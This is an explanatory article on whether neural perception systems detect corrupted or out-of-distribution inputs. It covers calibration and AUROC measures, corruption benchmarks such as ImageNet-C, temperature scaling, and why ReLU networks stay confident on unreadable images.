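# Whether neural perception systems know when their inputs have become untrustworthy

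## What would it mean for a perception system to know that its input is bad?

A neural perception system is software that turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into statements about a scene. For example, it might report that a photograph shows a cat, that a pedestrian is standing at the edge of the road, or that a runway corner lies at a certain pixel. Engineers build these systems for cars, hospitals and aircraft, and train them on a fixed collection of images. In use, the systems encounter fog, scratched lenses, failing sensors and objects that were not in those images, and some of their answers will be wrong. The harm these errors do depends a good deal on whether the system also gives a warning. With a warning, a car can rely on its other sensors and a clinic can pass the scan to a doctor. An error without a warning is called a silent failure.

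The goal as usually stated, that a system should "know" when its input has gone bad, combines several things that researchers can measure separately.

### From pixels to a confidence

The simplest perception network is an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. It passes the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them; training sets the weights. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, or internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the whole as two parts: a feature extractor, which reduces the image to a list of features, and a classification layer, which turns that list into one score per label. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax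 function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. With K labels and logits z, the probability of label k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax uses the exponential function to convert them into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network's answer is "cat", and its output confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer, is about 94%. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6, the confidence rises to 99%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the exponential's fast growth as one reason high confidences are so common. The probabilities must also add up to one across the listed labels, which don't include one for an unreadable image.

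Object detectors return a box, a label and a confidence for each object they find. In thick fog a detector may return no boxes at all, just as it would for an empty road. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that an absence of detections is not evidence of reliable perception.

### Is the answer right, and is the input fit to read?

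Output confidence is relevant to the first of these questions. The second requires input-quality awareness, which is a signal somewhere in the system that tracks whether the input is good enough to interpret, regardless of the answer. Becker and colleagues express reliability as a product of a prediction term and an input term.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) includes a small demonstration that bad inputs and wrong outputs don't always go together. It tests a classifier for small pictures of ten kinds of thing (cats, trucks, ships and so on) on increasingly brightened test pictures. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. At the highest setting the pictures look badly overexposed, but the network still labels more than a third of them correctly. It also gets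 about one in sixteen of the originals wrong.

A system can correctly detect that a picture is overexposed but be wrong to conclude that the label "cat" must be false, and it can still mislabel a picture that it correctly judges to be sharp and well lit. A clear photograph of an animal halfway between two breeds should produce low confidence, so low confidence does not necessarily mean that the input is bad.

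Guérin and colleagues use the term model scope for the set of inputs that a given network answers correctly. A second network trained on the same pictures will have a different scope. They hold that a monitor (a component that accepts or rejects predictions at run time) should detect errors, and that unfamiliar input is only a proxy for them. That seems right where wrong answers are the only harm. It is less convincing when a camera is slowly icing over, because an operator would want a warning before the first mistake.

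### What can be wrong with an input

Corruption is damage such as noise, blur, fog or compression that leaves the correct label unchanged. Sensor degradation is a loss of quality that arises at or in front of the sensor, such as dirt, glare, darkness or a dropped signal. Both come in degrees, so it is hard to say where "bad" begins. Guérin and colleagues ask whether images at brightness factor two should count as abnormal when four in five answers are still correct, and whether a picture of a dog brightened almost to white is still a picture of a dog.

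Covariate shift is a change in what inputs look like while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Strictly speaking, corruption is one case of it, and Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) use the term that way in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Clean images can also be shifted. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. The drawings are legible but differ from the training images. Scans from another hospital's machine can raise the same problem.

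An input can also be semantically novel, meaning that the image is clean but shows something outside the classes the model was trained on. Li and colleagues imagine a classifier for cats and dogs that receives an image of an airplane. Both possible labels are wrong, but the classifier may still choose one with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

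Deliberate tampering is a fourth kind, in which an attacker changes an image, often imperceptibly, so that the network fails.

Researchers commonly call any input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD, whether it differs in appearance or in the kind of object it shows. The term therefore covers problems with different remedies. A dirty lens needs wiping, an unfamiliar hospital scanner requires new training data, and an unknown object requires a longer list of labels. A method that detects one kind of problem can also miss another. Becker and colleagues warn that OOD methods may flag a clean but novel scene and let a degraded one through.

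### Measuring the two judgments

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence. A test set is finite, so in practice one sorts the n predictions into M bins of similar confidence and compares averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

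$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. Guo and colleagues found that the accurate, deep networks of 2017 were markedly overconfident by this measure, even on ordinary test images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported families of networks that were accurate and well calibrated, so neural networks are not inherently overconfident on ordinary images.

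The other two measures concern ranking. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from another, with ties counting half. Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. Input-detection AUROC is the chance that a random bad input gets a higher warning score than a random good one. For both, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0. When low confidence is the only warning available, the warning score ranks inputs in reverse order of confidence.

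A network's confidence can rank inputs well even when it is badly calibrated. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with a mean confidence of 91%. That is far too high for images that contain no digits, but real digits mostly got even higher confidence, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90.

A hypothetical example shows how the measures relate. Suppose a network classifies 2,000 images, 1,000 clean and 1,000 foggy. It gets 95% of the clean images and 55% of the foggy ones right, for a total of 1,500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. Now suppose four versions of the network give these same answers but with different confidence levels.

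| Confidence attached | ECE | Input-detection AUROC | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every image | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% on clean, 55% on foggy | 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 99% on clean, 98% on foggy | 0.235 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first version is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm. Its confidence is always 75% and it is right 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence carries no information about any particular image. Valdenegro-Toro lists this among the degenerate cases of calibration, and Ovadia and colleagues make the same objection to ECE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, avoids this problem. Applied to the confidence alone, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is 0.1875 for the first version and 0.1475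 for the second (lower is better).

The zero also depends on the mix of foggy and clean images. The first version is 20 points overconfident on the foggy images and 20 points underconfident on the clean ones, and these errors cancel in the pooled figure. An ECE over mixed data can therefore hide overconfidence on damaged images, which is a good reason to measure calibration separately at each level of damage, as Ovadia and colleagues did in their benchmark.

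The second version separates fog from clear air perfectly, but its error-detection AUROC is only 0.77 because detecting fog doesn't show which foggy answers are wrong. There are 1,500 × 500 = 750,000 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 427,500 of them, the right answer comes from a clean image and the wrong one from a foggy image, so the ranking is correct. In another 295,000, both answers come from the same weather, so they tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (427,500 + 147,500) / 750,000, or about 0.77.

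The third version lowers confidence on foggy images by a single point, which is enough for a perfect input-detection AUROC. An engineer could set an alarm at 98.5%, but a person who reads "98%" on a foggy image would see no reason for alarm, although only 55% of the answers on foggy images are correct. The last version is an imaginary oracle, since a softmax over K labels can't give its top label less than 1/K. Its confidence always matches whether its answer is correct, but it is a mediocre fog detector because over half of the foggy answers are correct and deserve full confidence.

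### Where the uncertainty comes from

Researchers also classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs a little, and further readings are just as noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A network trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat will be poor at recognizing cats, and training it on more pictures of cats will help.

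Epistemic uncertainty could serve as the alarm for unfamiliar input, but the uncertainty that fog causes is not always clearly epistemic or aleatoric. If the training set contained no fog, adding foggy images will reduce the uncertainty, so it is epistemic. If the fog is so thick that a pedestrian and a post produce the same pixels, no number of foggy images will tell them apart and the uncertainty looks aleatoric, yet a radar might resolve it immediately. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that there are cases like this, where the uncertainty is not aleatoric and one observation of a different kind removes it, but no amount of data of the same kind does. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) sensibly concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource.

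Even the amount of epistemic uncertainty is open to dispute, because the term has more than one definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models that contradict each other. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. An "epistemic uncertainty" score is therefore best read as the output of a particular formula, and whether it rises on bad input has to be tested.

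### Encoded, expressed, acted on

In the weakest sense, a perception system knows that its input is bad if its activations encode that information. The standard test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's activations to tell, for example, foggy images from clear ones. The pixels also contain this information, so a successful probe shows only that the network's layers have preserved it in a form that a simple classifier can read, not that the network uses it.

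In a stronger sense, a system knows its input is bad if its output shows this, through lower confidence or a separate quality score that anyone downstream can read. ECE and the two AUROCs apply to this sense. In the strongest sense, the system acts on the information by discarding the prediction, slowing the vehicle, switching to another sensor or calling a person.

Work on automatic landing shows how these can differ. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate four points on a runway, then broke its internal features down into 512 recurring patterns. They sorted the patterns into content, such as runway edges and markings, and style, a category meant for things like haze, color grading and time of day. The final layer puts almost all its weight on content, so information about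 appearance is present inside the network but has very little influence on the output, which consists only of the four positions. The researchers then added a monitor that reads 34 of the patterns and lets the system discard a prediction. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. Most of those 34 patterns are content, so the monitor seems to respond more to missing runway features than to haze.

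A system can act on bad input without involving the neural network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) placed three monitors in sequence around a runway detector. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The second computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. Both run before the detector. The third compares the detector's internal features with those from correct detections.

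For monitors that act, Dario and colleagues count the dangerous images filtered out, the dangerous images let through and the safe images rejected. The foggy example shows why the last count matters. Discarding every answer that the second version of the network gives with less than 75% confidence would remove 450 of its 500 errors. It would also remove more than a third of the network's correct answers, 550 in all.

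## What happens to confidence when images are corrupted?

To measure how output confidence responds to damage, researchers need images whose correct label and amount of damage are known. They usually make them by corrupting a labeled test set with software.

### How a corruption benchmark works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the benchmark that most of the studies below use or imitate. It is called ImageNet-C, and it starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An algorithm applies 15 types of corruption at five severities, which gives 75 damaged copies of the test set. The types fall into four groups:

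- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the corruptions imitate effects that occur in real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Where possible, the algorithm varies the corruption between images, for example by generating a different fog cloud for each one. The label never changes, so a photograph of a frog is still labeled a frog at severity five, even though some of the damage at that level is extreme.

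Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. They supply four extra types for tuning, including spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens. They also made a small-image version, CIFAR-10-C, from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10.

Their own scores measure accuracy and ignore confidence. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, made 77% as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet, a network from 2012. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images, and the accuracy it lost to corruption was 105% of what AlexNet lost. From AlexNet to ResNet, classifiers had become more accurate but no better at withstanding corruption. Some later designs did withstand it better, such as ResNeXt-50, which lost only 89% as much accuracy as AlexNet.

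### The founding study

Later in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues also measured confidence. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 types of corruption at five severities, or 80 settings for each dataset. Ideally, confidence would fall as much as accuracy, so that calibration stayed the same while performance got worse.

They compared the ordinary softmax confidence with six alternatives. Temperature scaling, explained below, adjusts the confidence after training. An ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Dropout averages many runs of one network with random units switched off, and stochastic variational inference (SVI) is a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the network's weights. Two variants that need less computation apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only. Full SVI was too hard to get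 working on ImageNet.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption became more severe. The table gives the median and upper-quartile expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets, so a quarter of the sets had an ECE at least as large as the second figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
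|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

The methods differ little at low severities. As damage increases, ensembles are the best calibrated, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. Ensembles also have the highest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods are about as badly calibrated as the ordinary network. The advantage of ensembles doesn't seem to come from size alone, since networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks were enough for most of the gain.

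The ranking of methods depends somewhat on the measure. On ImageNet, dropout more than halves the ordinary network's median expected calibration error (ECE), so its confidence matches its accuracy better on average. But its predictions as a whole are slightly less informative, with a median Brier score of 0.754 against the ordinary network's 0.733 (lower is better). Ensembles do best on both measures, with a median Brier score of 0.667.

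The ranking also depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SVI had the lowest accuracy on the normal test set but the best Brier score by a wide margin once the digits were heavily rotated or displaced. Ensembles did best on most of the other tasks, including those on news articles and bacterial DNA. On a dataset of online advertisements in which category values were randomly replaced, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

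### Why a temperature fitted on clean images fails

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above one lowers confidence and a temperature below one raises it. With the logits 4, 1 and 0 from the cat example, a temperature of 2 reduces the confidence in "cat" from 94% to 74%. The largest logit remains the largest, so the answer and the accuracy stay the same. To choose T, an engineer takes labeled images that the network did not train on and finds the value that makes their correct labels most probable.

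Temperature scaling works well on ordinary test images. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the expected calibration error of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%, and of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. But they assumed that the images used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when the test images are corrupted.

Suppose a network with two labels produces logits that differ by 4 on every clean image, which gives a confidence of 98%, but only 90% of its answers are right. A temperature of 1.82 lowers the confidence to 90%, which matches the accuracy. If fog reduces the difference to 3 and the accuracy to 60%, the same temperature gives a confidence of 84%, which is 24 points too high. A temperature of 7.4 would correct the confidence on foggy images but lower it to 63% on clean ones. No single temperature is right for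 both, and the method does not detect whether an image is clean or foggy.

A network can stay calibrated when its inputs shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the exact condition under which calibration carries over from one set of inputs to another. For the top label, the network must be right equally often in both sets on the inputs that receive a given confidence. If it is right on 80% of the clear images to which it assigns 80% confidence, it must also be right on 80% of the foggy images to which it assigns 80%, though there may be fewer of them. In the two-label example, the condition fails because the logits shrink much less than the accuracy does.

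An obvious remedy is to fit the temperature on damaged images. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) added random noise at ten strengths to the fitting images and tested on other kinds of damage. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the average ECE was 0.323 without scaling, 0.158 with a temperature fitted on clean images and 0.053 with one fitted on noisy images. The ImageNet results were mixed. Fitting on noisy images made almost no difference for ResNet-50 (0.049 and 0.050) and roughly doubled the error for VGG19, from 0.045 to 0.093.

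Even the good results warrant some caution because Tomani and colleagues pooled all strengths of damage before computing each ECE, so opposite errors on light and heavy damage may partly cancel.

### Newer networks that start out underconfident

The networks in the 2019 study became more overconfident as images got worse. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some later networks behave differently. They compared three established designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer designs date from 2022 and 2023, and the versions tested had all been extensively pretrained on a larger collection of images. The researchers tested the networks on ImageNet, 95 corrupted versions of it (19 types at five severities) and two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh sample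 collected in the same way as the original, and ImageNet-A is a selection of photographs that an earlier ResNet misclassified.

On clean images, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. Unusually, the newer networks' confidence was lower than their accuracy.

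As corruption became more severe, expected calibration error (ECE) rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. ECE split the same way on ImageNet-V2, rising by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and falling by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

The fall in ECE doesn't establish that newer networks are better at recognizing bad input. A network could assign 77% confidence to every image and label 86% of clean images correctly, giving it an ECE of 0.09. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 77%, its ECE falls to zero and it looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence hasn't changed. If accuracy falls further, to 60%, the ECE rises to 0.17.

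Hekler and colleagues offer much the same explanation for the real networks. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the original error in a network that starts out underconfident. Their recalibration results support this explanation. Fitting temperature scaling on clean images gives an underconfident network a temperature below one, which raises its confidence on damaged images too. This cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest severities, because the network was no longer underconfident enough to offset the effect of the damage.

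The offset probably doesn't fully explain the difference between newer and older networks. The gap between confidence and accuracy also moved less in the newer networks, and after recalibration they still had lower ECE, even under severe shift. Their confidence may follow the damage more closely, or they may simply lose less accuracy, which leaves a smaller drop for confidence to match. ECE can't distinguish between these explanations.

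The improvement also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted ones. ECE rose with the error rate in all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar images, rather than from the networks' design.

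### Satellite images under cloud

If that is right, networks pretrained on satellite images should hold up well when classifying satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a test using 16 encoders, or feature extractors. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial imagery, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only a simple classification layer on top of each. They then applied simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to four datasets.

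On clean images, the two trained groups had nearly equal accuracy, at 85% and 84%. On corrupted images, the encoders trained on satellite imagery were worse calibrated than the other trained group in every case.

| Average ECE | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, satellite pretraining | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Cloud, ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
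| Sensor noise, satellite pretraining | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, satellite pretraining | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur, ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Average accuracy under cloud fell from 84% to 34% at severity three and 15% at severity five. Confidence fell much less, so nearly every encoder became overconfident. This suggests that pretraining on similar images may not be enough to prevent overconfidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the kind of training may matter more, since training on ordinary photographs often includes blurred and recolored copies. The groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size, so the cause is still uncertain.

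The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. At severity three, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Lehmann and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset. At cloud severity three, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Some encoders changed much more, in both directions. The ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, fell by 0.066, while that of Swin-Tiny, which was trained on ordinary photographs, rose by 0.069. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny had an ECE of 0.09, the best of all 16 encoders at that severity. The rise suggests that the fitted temperature increased its confidence. If so, Swin-Tiny had started out underconfident, and part of its good result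 came from the same offset as EVA's.

Ensembles helped somewhat, lowering the average ECE at severity three by about 0.04 for the satellite encoders and by less than 0.01 for the others. For Prithvi, they reduced ECE at severity three but increased it at severity five. This was a narrower test of ensembles than the one in 2019, because the five members shared one encoder and differed only in the classification layer, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks. If cloud barely changes the features the encoder produces, all five layers receive the same misleading input.

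The third remedy replaced the classification layer with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that produces a range of possible functions instead of one. Under heavy cloud, it helped more than the other remedies, roughly halving the ECE at similar accuracy. But it also tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, and the researchers had to change its configuration before it would train reliably. If this added error on clean images is underconfidence, some of the gain under cloud may again come from the model being less confident to begin with.

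### Synthetic damage, averages and ranking

All the corruptions in these studies come from software. ImageNet photographs carry no record of distance, so the fog in ImageNet-C can't thicken toward the horizon as real fog does. The benchmark also applies one main corruption at a time, while noise, blur and water on the lens can all affect a camera at night in the rain. Severity levels aren't physical units. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the opacity of their clouds to each dataset, so severity three means something different on each. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A contain real photographs, but their difficulty doesn't come from a failing sensor. The benchmarks are still useful for finding failures, since a network that is overconfident in simulated fog gives little reason to trust it in real fog. A good score is weaker evidence that the network can be trusted there.

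The results are also averages over thousands of images, whereas a deployed camera produces one image at a time, with no label or severity rating. An operator can't use an ECE of 0.05 at severity three to determine whether a particular image is unreadable.

The larger problem is that ECE measures calibration, while using confidence as a warning depends on ranking. In the two-label example, the image with the larger difference between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling can bring the ECE on clean images to zero without changing the error-detection or input-detection AUROC. With more labels, temperature scaling can change the order, but it isn't designed to improve it. ECE at each severity is still a common test of new methods. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), for example, reports it for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

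Lehmann and colleagues tested whether confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. They discarded the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The gain shrank to almost nothing as corruption increased, partly because low accuracy limits the possible gain. When only 15% of predictions are right, discarding a tenth of all predictions raises accuracy by less than two points, even if every discarded prediction is wrong. But a second measure, which compares the ranking by confidence with a perfect ranking, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity three (zero is perfect), so confidence did become a poorer guide to which predictions were wrong.

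They infer that a system can't detect shift from its own confidence. Their test doesn't establish this, because it ranked right and wrong answers within a single severity and did not compare cloudy images with clear ones. There is some evidence that confidence carries information about the input. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corruption with a less visible kind of shift, in which a network meets unfamiliar varieties of the classes it knows. The corruption in each comparison was just strong enough to reduce accuracy as much as the unfamiliar varieties did. Average confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the unfamiliar varieties. Visible damage therefore lowers confidence more than an equally harmful change in content does, but a drop in the average does not show how often a damaged image gets lower confidence than a clean one.

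## Why can a network stay confident about an image it cannot read?

Damage to an image usually lowers a network's confidence, but by less than it lowers accuracy. This is partly because of the softmax formula and partly because of how training shapes the layers before it. Object detectors also discard their lowest-confidence detections, which adds to the problem.

### Softmax only compares labels

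Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 4, 1 and 0 from the cat example give "cat" a probability of 93.6%. So do 14, 11 and 10, and so do −6, −9 and −10, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. With two labels, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

where g is the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one.

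Softmax discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. The standard training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't train the network to make that level high for a clear photograph and low for a murky one. If fog lowers the "cat" and "dog" logits of a two-class network by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same and so does the confidence.

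Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that softmax is the correct function for turning logits into estimates of each label's probability. But those estimates are based on the training images, and softmax has no term for whether a new image resembles them.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers, including the ResNets in the corruption studies, apply a function called ReLU between layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes such a network almost certain of its classification.

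The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, and each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula in each. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves along a ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the logit for label k is

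$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are that region's weights and constant for the label. The constants stay fixed while the first terms grow in proportion to α. Unless two labels tie for the fastest growth, one pulls away from all the others and its confidence approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two labels have identical weights in a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

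Suppose a network is choosing between two labels whose scores differ by 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62%. If we ignore the network's bias terms, multiplying the input by 2 doubles the gap to 1 and raises the confidence to 73%. Multiplying the input by 5 raises it to 92%, and multiplying by 10 raises it to 99.3%, although the input contains no more information than before. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. With a temperature of 2, the network reaches the same confidences when the input is multiplied by twice as much.

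*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyzed training and reached a related result, proving that the predictions of very wide feedforward ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin. Hein and colleagues also proved that the predictions of radial basis function networks, which depend on the distance to stored training examples, instead approach an even split between the labels far from the data. Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt use smoother functions than ReLU and rescale their features between layers, so the theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly cover them.

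To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

A real image can't be scaled up indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. When the multiplied noise was clipped back to the valid range, over 98% of the images still received more than 95% confidence, so extreme confidence is possible even with valid pixel values. But these images are strange, since at a factor of 8, clipping sets almost nine-tenths of the color values to full brightness. Fog blends each pixel with a pale gray and blur averages neighboring pixels, so both reduce contrast, which is closer to shrinking the input than to stretching it. The theorem shows that a ReLU network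 has no built-in tendency to become less confident far from its training data, but it doesn't by itself explain overconfidence in fog or blur.

Training can make a network less confident about some unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every label for noise images and for the nearby images it classified most confidently. Mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, and the error rate on normal test images didn't rise. Confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, whose photographs of other objects most resembled the training images, it stayed at 76%.

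### What the later layers discard

Classifier training rewards the same answer for every picture of a cat, whether it is bright, dark, sharp or slightly blurred. Engineers often strengthen this effect with augmentation, training on altered copies of each image under the original label. The network's later features then change little when the image changes in these ways. The classification layer receives only the last features, so if a foggy picture and a clear one produce the same last features, they get the same confidence.

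Invariance to image damage is useful while the network can still recognize the object, because its confidence is then justified. It becomes a problem when the damage has removed details the network needs for a correct answer and the final-layer features don't reflect that damage.

In *Disentangling Image Distortions in Deep Feature Space* (2020), Bianco, Celona and Napoletano measured where in a network the traces of image damage are strongest. They applied noise, blur and JPEG compression, each at nine strengths, to 29 photographs, then passed the 783 damaged images through five networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer, they scored from 0 to 1 how well the features separated the three kinds of damage into clusters.

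| Network | First layer tested | Best layer | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.57 | 0.62 (2nd of 5) | 0.50 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.44 | 0.66 (7th of 14) | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.73 (2nd of 5) | 0.46 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.52 | 0.81 (5th of 9) | 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.52 | 0.77 (5th of 13) | 0.43 |

The separation peaks in the early to middle layers and then declines, steeply in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but only slightly in SqueezeNet. Networks with random weights scored much lower, so training first builds features that are sensitive to damage, and later layers then give those features less weight. When Bianco and colleagues subtracted the features of the undamaged photograph, the order of the layers stayed the same in three of the five networks, which suggests that the picture's content isn't the only reason later layers score badly. The scores don't show that the information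 is gone from the last layer, because a trained probe might recover it even where the images don't form clusters.

The clusters also concern telling kinds of damage apart, which is a separate task from telling damaged images from clean ones. Becker and colleagues provide some evidence on the second task. They modeled the normal features at different stages of a ResNet and used the model to detect corrupted images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. At the highest severity, the input-detection AUROC was 0.74 with the three early stages and 0.62 with the two late ones. At the lowest severity, both were at chance. In a variant with a separate model for each stage, the early stages led by only 0.69 to 0.68.

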